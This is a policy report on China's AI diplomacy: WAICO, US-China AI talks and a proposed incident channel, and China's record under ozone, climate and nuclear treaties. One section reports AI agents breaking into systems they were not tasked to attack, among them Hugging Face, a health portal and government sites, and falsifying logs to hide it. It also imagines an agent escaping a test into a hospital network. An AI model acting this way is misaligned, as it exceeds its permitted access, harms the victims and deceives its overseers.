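China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, on the same day it released the Action Plan. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls it an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Although China calls the UN the main channel, it created WAICO outside the UN. UN Secretary-General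 António Guterres did not seem to object. He described WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. None were members of the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories, Xinhua reported.

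China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras worries about this low threshold because WAICO could begin work with hardly any members, and its future would be in doubt if few others joined.

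Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to create a fair environment for cooperation, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to address AI's risks together. Only the last is mainly about safety. The agreement then lists what WAICO will do:

- match supply and demand for AI among its members;
- help members build their AI capacity;
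- align strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice;
- support joint research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global AI governance that fits with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

None of the six items is mainly about safety. Most concern access, skills or trade, and Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed those priorities in November when he said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Safety could still come in through the third and fifth items, for instance if members agreed on a common test for dangerous capabilities.

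Other governments seem to want the same thing. Kazakhstan said it was joining to gain access to good practice, strengthen its AI capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to a summary published by Mail.ru. A country with few AI researchers can reasonably care more about training people than about a model that might escape its operators' control. But members that join for access are unlikely to press China to restrict its most capable models.

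Magliveras says WAICO members must pay annual contributions, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. He mentions no duty to report incidents, test models or restrain developers. A member can leave with a year's notice. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if its members approve, so an AI company could help fund training for people who may become its customers.

WAICO's two organs are a Secretariat and a Council, where members make decisions. The Council must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified and the minimum of 26 attended a meeting, 18 votes would be enough. In principle, other members could outvote China. This is a small concession on sovereignty, and it carries little risk for China, which founded and hosts the organisation and has few rivals in it.

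Magliveras thinks WAICO could become more important than its current functions suggest. Its members might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, and the UN would find it hard to ignore their work. If they adopted a rule on frontier AI, China would probably bear most of the burden, because no other signatory has an AI industry as advanced. China's acceptance of such a rule would be strong evidence of restraint, but the rule would not cover the United States or its developers.

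The agreement would also limit such a rule in two ways. WAICO covers only civilian AI, so it could not deal with military laboratories or the state use of cyber weapons that China's minister of state security seems to fear. Its support for open source could also conflict with safety for the most capable models. Beijing proposed export controls on some open-weight releases in October 2026, three months after it signed an agreement to encourage an open-source ecosystem.

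### Influence, or a voice for poorer countries?

Western critics see this diplomacy as a bid for power. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Chinese rules could spread through the bodies that set technical standards, to which Chinese authorities reported submitting 505 proposals in 2025, and through agreements with groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Wong and Fedasiuk consider a third route the most important: China sells its rules together with its technology. Since 2017, Chinese firms have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries.

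A government that buys a Chinese data centre and takes advice from Chinese consultants might then copy China's rules on training data because that is easiest. Chinese models would already comply, while an American company would have to build a censored version for that country, accept the damage to its reputation, or leave the market. This could well happen, but so far it is mostly a forecast. Wong and Fedasiuk's examples of spreading standards are announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese standards for Southeast Asia.

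Wang is more concerned about rights. She reads China's proposals as promoting cooperation between states, with little attention to anyone else, including the people those states govern. The Action Plan, for example, covers privacy but not freedom of expression or access to information. She cites a chatbot in Uganda, built on one of Alibaba's models, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. A state-centred system might therefore give Uganda's government a stronger voice and its critics a weaker one.

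She also shows how these partnerships can serve aims unrelated to AI. In a China-Africa action plan she quotes, the African side promises "firm support to China on issues relating to its core interests", the most obvious of which is Taiwan.

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls China's AI governance efforts largely self-serving. In it, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says China wants access to global models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage. The Strategist also doubts the campaign will succeed. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it, even among those that wanted binding rules.

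Defenders of China's approach can answer some of this. Poorer countries are missing from most of the groups that write AI rules, and Guterres argued in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as China's response to these countries' call for help in closing the technology gap. China has also made concrete offers, such as the 5,000 training places Xi promised in July. And a country can gain influence by providing something others want. Basu, who is critical of China's aims, points out that the United States shaped the rules of the internet in a way that reflected its values and benefited its companies.

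Basu also found in May 2026 that developing countries had not endorsed China's diplomatic push or backed its new institutions. The finding about institutions is out of date since the July signatures. The one about diplomacy may still hold, because a government can join WAICO for the training and ignore the politics. Basu expects many of these countries to keep working with China, Europe and the United States at once.

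China can therefore want influence and favourable norms while also giving poorer countries help and a say that they would not otherwise have. We can't infer much from either motive about whether it would accept a limit on dangerous AI, since the critics mostly worry about speech, surveillance and markets. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves say that China and the United States both want to keep AI from bioterrorists and cybercriminals. They want the United States to join multilateral talks so that China doesn't write the rules alone.

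### Sovereignty and harm that crosses borders

China's stress on sovereignty conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that AI harm has no borders. In the 2023 initiative, China asked countries to respect each other's sovereignty, obey each other's laws and accept each other's jurisdiction. For a company that sells a chatbot abroad, this means following local law. A government could appeal to the same principle if a foreign AI system attacked its hospitals, because the attack would have done damage on its territory without its consent. Joining a treaty is also a use of sovereignty, since nobody can force a state to sign.

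The phrase "national conditions" raises a harder problem. Suppose one country forbids the release of any model that can explain how to make a pathogen, and its neighbour decides its own conditions require no such rule. The first country's law then gives its people very little protection. If sovereignty means each government chooses its own minimum standard, it is incompatible with treating this kind of harm as borderless.

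China could resolve this by accepting a common minimum standard for dangers that cross borders and applying "national conditions" only to domestic matters. Its proposals already include risk-based testing and action against terrorists, as well as respect for national conditions. But China has not made clear which of these principles takes priority when they conflict.

Outside checks would be harder to reconcile with the principle, because inspectors who visit a data centre exercise a kind of authority on another state's territory. China could consent to that too, but it could also cite its own language as a reason to refuse. The WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, would not test whether China would consent, because it sets no limits on members that inspectors could verify.

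China's claim that all countries have an equal right to develop AI would also make a general cap difficult. Stopping every country at its current level would preserve the United States' lead and leave the poorest countries without advanced AI. Chinese diplomats could call that unjust in terms that most WAICO members already accept. The same objection would be much weaker against a ban on models that help terrorists.

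## What have China and the United States agreed on AI?

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Their leaders have also agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

American officials have described further agreements that China has not publicly confirmed. Their accounts alone are weak evidence of what China would accept, so it helps to keep these agreements separate from those both governments have confirmed.

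| Occasion | Both governments confirm | Only one government describes | Level of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | A first round of official talks on AI | | None |
| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | | 1 |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A plan for government talks on AI | US: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | None yet |
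| Washington summit, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US: a shared decision to say "super intelligence" | 2, once the channel works |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | A discussion of AI risks | US: human involvement in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails"; China: a pledge of more cooperation on AI | 1 at most |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author takes part in unofficial US-China exchanges, the Americans focused on misuse of AI, including misuse by China. The Chinese delegation, mostly diplomats and general policy officials, criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that the talks had not seriously dealt with frontier risks.

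No second round of talks followed, and this seems to have been more Washington's doing than Beijing's. A few months later, the United States organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, which had not yet launched CnAISDA and so had no obvious counterpart institute. After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks and dealt with China mainly over chips and computing power. The absence of a second round is therefore weak evidence that China avoids safety talks, although its delegation had given the Americans little reason to want another meeting.

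In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. This is a level 1 commitment, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to software. But the agreement names a specific danger, unlike many declarations on AI. Little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

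### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, probably helped restart official talks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic withheld it from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Geopolitechs describes the model as very good at finding software flaws and perhaps able to turn them quickly into working attacks. Anthropic said most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched or not yet safe to disclose. Singapore's cybersecurity agency asked the boards of all critical infrastructure operators to reassess the threat from AI.

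A model like Mythos can endanger other countries even if its developer is careful. Hospitals and banks around the world often run the same software, so a flaw that an American model finds may exist in Chinese networks too. If criminals stole the model, or built one like it, they could attack either country.

Washington had the same worry about Chinese models. Amodei estimated that China's best systems were six to twelve months behind Mythos, so a Chinese company might soon build an equivalent and perhaps publish its weights. Geopolitechs points out that if the United States restricted access to such models and China did not, terrorists and criminals could get them from China. Reviews before release would also slow American companies while their Chinese competitors caught up. American officials therefore had their own version of the externality argument, in which Chinese developers needed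 restraining.

On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. Two weeks later, a Chinese spokesperson said only that there was "no information available at this time". On 14 May, the day of the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI. He particularly wanted it to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models, TAG24 reported.

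The main written accounts of the summit didn't mention AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) focused on Taiwan and "strategic stability". AI also didn't come up the next day, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered seven questions about the summit's results (*Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) found that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine, a mismatch she calls "a mutually useful ambiguity".

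Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed part of Bessent's account on 19 May. He said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. We can therefore treat the dialogue as agreed in May and the protocol as an American aim.

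Beijing had reason to be wary of the protocol, because a serious promise to keep capable models from terrorists would restrict the open-weight releases that have served China well. Five months later, China's Commerce Ministry listed preventing misuse by "non-state actors" as one aim of its draft export controls. That is close to what Bessent wanted, but no public evidence shows that the draft resulted from the talks.

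### Rogue agents and the Washington summit

AI agents then began breaking into systems that nobody had told them to attack. VOA, an American government broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, OpenAI's agents also got into several US government websites, and reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed.

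These incidents were easier for rival governments to discuss than most cyberattacks, because neither government had ordered them. An American official could raise the danger without accusing China of anything, and a Chinese official could do so without accusing the United States. The two presidents had already agreed to talk when the July attack happened, so the rogue agents can't be the reason for the dialogue itself, but they may well be why the next summit produced a channel for incidents. The known victims in these cases were American or Australian, though, so Chinese officials still had to imagine a runaway foreign agent harming China.

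The first round of the new talks took place in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American side, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. The report covers AI in one sentence, after discussing trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

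The trade officials in charge, He and Bessent, are senior enough to get decisions from their leaders, which mattered more in September than technical knowledge. But the Americans complained in 2024 that China sent too many generalists to Geneva, and trade negotiators are unlikely to know more about frontier models than diplomats do. Putting them in charge of AI talks also ties those talks to the trade relationship. If the tariff truce collapses when it expires on 10 January 2027, the same officials would have to keep the AI dialogue going while fighting over tariffs.

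Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments published accounts of the outcome within a day. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. This time the White House described the outcomes in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

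The main difference was over vocabulary. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text kept "AI". Mint reported that a ministry spokesperson, asked about the term, said China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", which stops short of agreeing to use it.

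The difference could matter once officials write rules. Most researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system far more capable than people, which does not yet exist. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an "SI incident" might say that an ordinary agent had caused it. The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", is similarly ambiguous. For now, both sides probably understand each other well enough.

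### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Shanghai hospital's network, Chinese investigators might think the US government was attacking. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He called a hotline "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times.

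The September texts did not explain what would happen in such a case. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Three specialists described to VOA in fairly concrete terms what it would take.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to require by law that their major AI companies report serious incidents, because officials can't warn a foreign government about something they don't know about. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo also expects the channel would need its own technical staff, either in existing AI safety bodies or new ones, and thinks its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

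In the hospital example, the company would alert the US government, whose staff would decide whether the incident passed the threshold. They would then tell their Chinese counterparts how to recognise the agent and shut it out. Chinese staff would compare this with what the hospital was seeing. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, the news should quickly reach both leaders.

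| What the channel needs | What existed in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A duty on AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government | No general federal AI law in the United States; a Chinese adviser was still calling for mandatory reporting in December |
| A shared threshold for notifying the other country | None published |
| Technical staff at both ends | None announced, though both countries have AI safety bodies that might host them |
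| Rules to protect sensitive information | None published |

The US body most likely to host the staff is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already evaluated DeepSeek's V4. CnAISDA is the obvious Chinese counterpart, but its official standing is unclear, and in an emergency the Americans would want a contact who could reach a minister at any hour.

The threshold for reporting an incident may be the hardest part to negotiate. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered the hospital's network without authorisation but did no damage, Triolo's threshold would require a report and Chan's would not.

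Triolo's trigger seems better suited to preventing a crisis, because investigators may suspect a foreign government as soon as they find an intruder, before anything breaks. It would also produce many more reports, each of which might reveal something about a company's systems, so a government worried about secrecy would prefer Chan's version.

Officials would also have to decide how to treat deliberate attacks, which Sisson separates from research accidents. Neither government is likely to report its own cyber operations, but the channel could still help with an attack by criminals or terrorists, particularly one that used models from both countries. Stephen Wu, an investor who also commented on the plan, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. American companies often accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, so an American official might use the channel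 to complain about what Beijing would regard as a commercial dispute.

Even with a perfect procedure, the other side might not believe the call, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim it was an accident. The caller would need to offer evidence the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using, and the attack would have to stop. Triolo's point about sensitive information matters here because the most convincing evidence may also be what the company least wants to share.

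A warning channel still requires much less trust than a limit on AI development. In the earlier payoff table, a state that held back gave up an advantage whether or not its rival did the same. But a state that admits to an accident can benefit directly, because it may avoid retaliation for an attack it never ordered. It is tempted to keep quiet when the victim hasn't noticed. A domestic duty to report accidents would make staying silent harder for companies, but not for governments.

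China's agreement to set up the channel, a level 2 commitment, is the firmest result of the bilateral talks so far. If Beijing used the channel to report an embarrassing failure by a Chinese company, that would be much better evidence that China is willing to join international AI safety rules.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This exchange would still be level 2. It could lead to level 3 if Chinese and American testers then used the same tests, so that each could interpret the other's results.

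Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In its readout, China called for closer coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The readout left out American chip controls, although Washington had tightened them three days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese side had made such restrictions its main subject in Geneva. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, had suggested in May that handling the chip dispute in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

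This bears on the fourth test of China's motives, whether Beijing keeps safety contacts open when relations sour. China did keep them open despite a fresh dispute over chips, which is mildly encouraging. But Xi had other reasons to be friendly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best chance of stopping further export controls. China may have been protecting its relationship with Trump, with the AI talks benefiting as a side effect. A real breakdown in relations would show whether China values the safety contacts for their own sake.

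According to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI. The US had not published its own account by the following day, and most of what we know about the American version comes from remarks by Bessent and Trump on 20 November.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included this agreement. Bessent's account could be accurate, since it fits Xi's general language about human control. But neither country had joined a multilateral declaration on military AI in Spain that February,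 and Beijing may have understood the conversation as much vaguer than an agreement.

Bessent's wording is vague. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a target for a single drone, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a war. A person who presses a button a few seconds after a machine recommends a strike could also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to resist a strict rule.

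TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Based on Bessent's account, it is a level 1 commitment that covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement but has a weaker basis, because only one side has described it publicly.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). For now this is a statement of intent. The guardrails could belong at any of the four levels, or never be put in place.

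It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place as a separate meeting. VOA had reported that it was expected around or during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, but press coverage of the summit describes no such session. Bessent sat beside Trump when the leaders met, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the round, or officials may have met without announcing it. Either way, the public has seen no exchange of testing methods.

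There was little visible progress on the incident channel either. The Straits Times said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which sounds weaker than the September promise to establish one. The weaker phrasing may only be the newspaper's, but the newspaper also reported that it was still unclear what the mechanism would cover and how it would work.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. Sun says a key measure of success is whether earlier agreements become working arrangements, and for AI that would mean a named official at each end of the channel and a published definition of an incident.

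### Would the United States accept global rules?

An international safety regime needs the United States as much as China, and Trump has rejected such a regime. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. At the same summit, Xi called for coordination on AI risks.

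A day later, Trump promised joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but is willing to make a deal directly with another leader. He also had domestic reasons to sound more cautious, since he had just replaced the White House's cyber director after a growing number of technology outages. But in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so it is hard to know how long the new position will last.

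Some American politicians want far stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. A future president or Congress could take a very different view from Trump's. That makes it harder for Beijing to rely on anything he agrees to.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers already doubt American commitments for this reason. They fear that China could make real concessions, only for Congress or a later administration to undermine the deal and then accuse China of breaking it. Some also think the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. Chan thinks Trump is different, because his confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to approve talks. But Chan still calls an arms control treaty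 for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that the September results were close to the most the relationship could bear.

The two governments also favour different forums. China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and founded WAICO in July, while Trump prefers to deal with Xi alone. Some Chinese analysts worry that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Beijing accepted such an arrangement anyway in September, so it evidently does not insist on talking through the UN.

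American opposition makes it much easier for China to call for global rules, because a government that expects Washington to block a treaty can support one in speeches without preparing its own companies for the limits. China's appeals may still be sincere, but we haven't seen how Beijing would respond to a serious offer. A modest first step would be to propose that both countries test whether new models can help with biological weapons and share the results with each other.

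## How has China behaved under treaties on other cross-border harms?

Neither the United States nor China has offered the other a binding limit on AI, so the best evidence of how China might respond to one comes from older treaties. China accepted strict limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, but it sets its own climate targets and refuses to limit its nuclear arsenal. It also promised to report disease outbreaks, then withheld information about the worst one. Four factors may help explain these differences: whether China itself suffered from the harm, whether it was behind other countries, whether others paid it or gave it easier terms, and whether outsiders could catch it cheating.

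### Why China waited to join the ozone treaty

The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, damage it no matter which country emits them. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production and use of CFCs and similar chemicals. China sent observers to the preparatory talks but did not sign.

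Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol, according to *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003), which drew on interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission feared that the treaty would hold back the economy, and the chemical ministry worried about its newly opened factories. But the ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join, because countries in the treaty could not buy CFC refrigerators from countries outside it. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed money and technology for developing countries.

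China had a strong bargaining position as the developing world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1989 its delegates proposed an international fund, with India's support. Both countries argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. Members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund a year later, and China joined the treaty on 14 June 1991. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) shows that China's entry raised the fund to $200 million for its first three years. Like other developing countries, China also had until 2010 to end CFC production, while industrialised countries stopped in 1996.

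China accepted limits on CFCs in 1991 because the terms had improved, though in 1988 it could reasonably have seemed that it never would. Concern about the ozone layer helped, since research by a Peking University chemist had persuaded some leaders that the problem was real. But China did not join until that concern was combined with the threat to its exports and the offer of money.

### What the fund paid for

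The fund paid for replacement technology, training and better record-keeping. From 1998, China received money for whole industrial sectors in yearly instalments that depended on meeting each year's targets, which gave it a continuing reason to comply.

China initially missed its own voluntary targets for ozone-depleting chemicals, exceeding them in 1996 by 94% for production and 65% for consumption. Zhao and Ortolano blame weak administration. The national environment agency kept local environmental bureaus out of the programme, and some bureaus believed it did so to control the fund's money. Industrial ministries had a reason to overstate consumption, because higher figures could bring more aid. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no aid, and many had never heard of the restrictions.

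From 1997, the agency had the local bureaus inspect factories and check the ministries' figures. By the end of 1999, China had met the treaty's first binding requirement, a freeze on CFCs. The World Bank (2013), which helped run the projects, reports that China later stopped producing CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, nearly three years early.

The payments continued with HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products but also damage the ozone layer. UNEP (2013) announced up to $380 million for China to end industrial production of HCFCs by 2030. In 2026 China banned HCFCs in one common type of insulating foam, according to Climate Cooperation China.

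### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, should have been disappearing from the air after 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that emissions had started to rise again. Measurements at remote sites around the world showed that the gas was declining more slowly than before. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

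Finding the country responsible for the rise in CFC-11 emissions required stations closer to the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined readings from a South Korean island and a Japanese one with weather data to work out where polluted air had come from. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

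Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, reviewed the evidence for the treaty's members:

| Change in CFC-11 emissions | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| World, from 2002–2012 to 2014–2016 | up 13,000 ± 5,000 |
| Eastern China, from 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | up 7,000 ± 4,000 |
| Eastern China, from 2014–2017 to 2019 | down 10,000 ± 3,000 |

They estimated that eastern China accounted for 60% of the global increase, with an uncertainty range of 20% to 100%. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because few regions have monitoring stations downwind. Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that the Chinese emissions came from new production rather than from old foam or refrigerators.

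Investigators found that the CFC-11 was probably being used to make foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, surveyed 21 foam companies in ten provinces, and 18 confirmed that they used it. One factory owner in Shandong said it was cheaper than the substitutes, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. Foam was also the industry where small firms had escaped the early programme. This looks more like weak enforcement than a decision by Beijing to cheat, although air measurements can't show what officials knew.

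The government acted quickly once the evidence was public. Officials in Shandong closed factories in the summer of 2018, and national inspections followed, continuing into 2019. Inspectors found much less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so China never fully accounted for the gas. But by 2019 emissions from eastern China were back to roughly their level before 2013. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode would delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and by up to about three years over Antarctica.

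Later measurements of related gases are mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the fall as evidence of a successful phase-out. But eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFCs, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. That does not prove a violation, because factories are still allowed to use the chemical as a raw material.

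China's record on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is more troubling. China accepted an amendment covering it in 2021, but the duty to destroy it applies only "to the extent practicable". In 2023 global emissions were five times what countries had reported, with 40% traced to eastern China, according to EHN's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*. Measurement helped end the CFC-11 violations because everyone agreed that production was illegal. The HFC-23 rule is vaguer, so outsiders can detect the gas and still be unable to show a violation.

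### Climate

China has been the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide for about two decades, and it suffers from floods and heatwaves itself. It ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on the basis that only developed countries had to cut their emissions. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, Chinese negotiators resisted binding cuts and American demands for outside verification. They accepted a weaker process of international consultation that respected national sovereignty.

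The 2015 Paris Agreement made joining much easier because each country sets its own target. China now says its emissions will peak before 2030, fall 7% to 10% below the peak by 2035 and reach net zero before 2060. Foreign experts review each country's reports, but the agreement requires the reviews to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and a country that misses its target faces no penalty.

Outsiders also find it harder to check emissions of carbon dioxide than of CFC-11. Carbon dioxide has many natural and legal sources, so reviewers depend heavily on national statistics. In 2015, revised Chinese figures showed that China had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported.

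China stayed in the Paris Agreement both times the United States left. That counts against the idea that China would abandon any agreement its rival abandoned, although staying required little sacrifice. By then, Chinese companies were selling much of the world's solar equipment and many of its batteries, so China could profit from other countries' efforts to cut emissions. China was much more willing to promise emissions limits once it had alternatives to fossil fuels to sell.

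### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the least encouraging case. China rejected the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, which it saw as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the next year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it took effect. By then, joining required China to give up relatively little, since the treaty lets it keep its weapons while forbidding most other countries to acquire any.

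China kept testing nuclear weapons while governments negotiated a complete test ban. It conducted its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the ban that September but has never ratified it. The United States hasn't ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the ban is still not in force.

A worldwide network of stations, some of them in China, already monitors for nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Inspectors cannot visit the site to settle the matter until the treaty takes effect.

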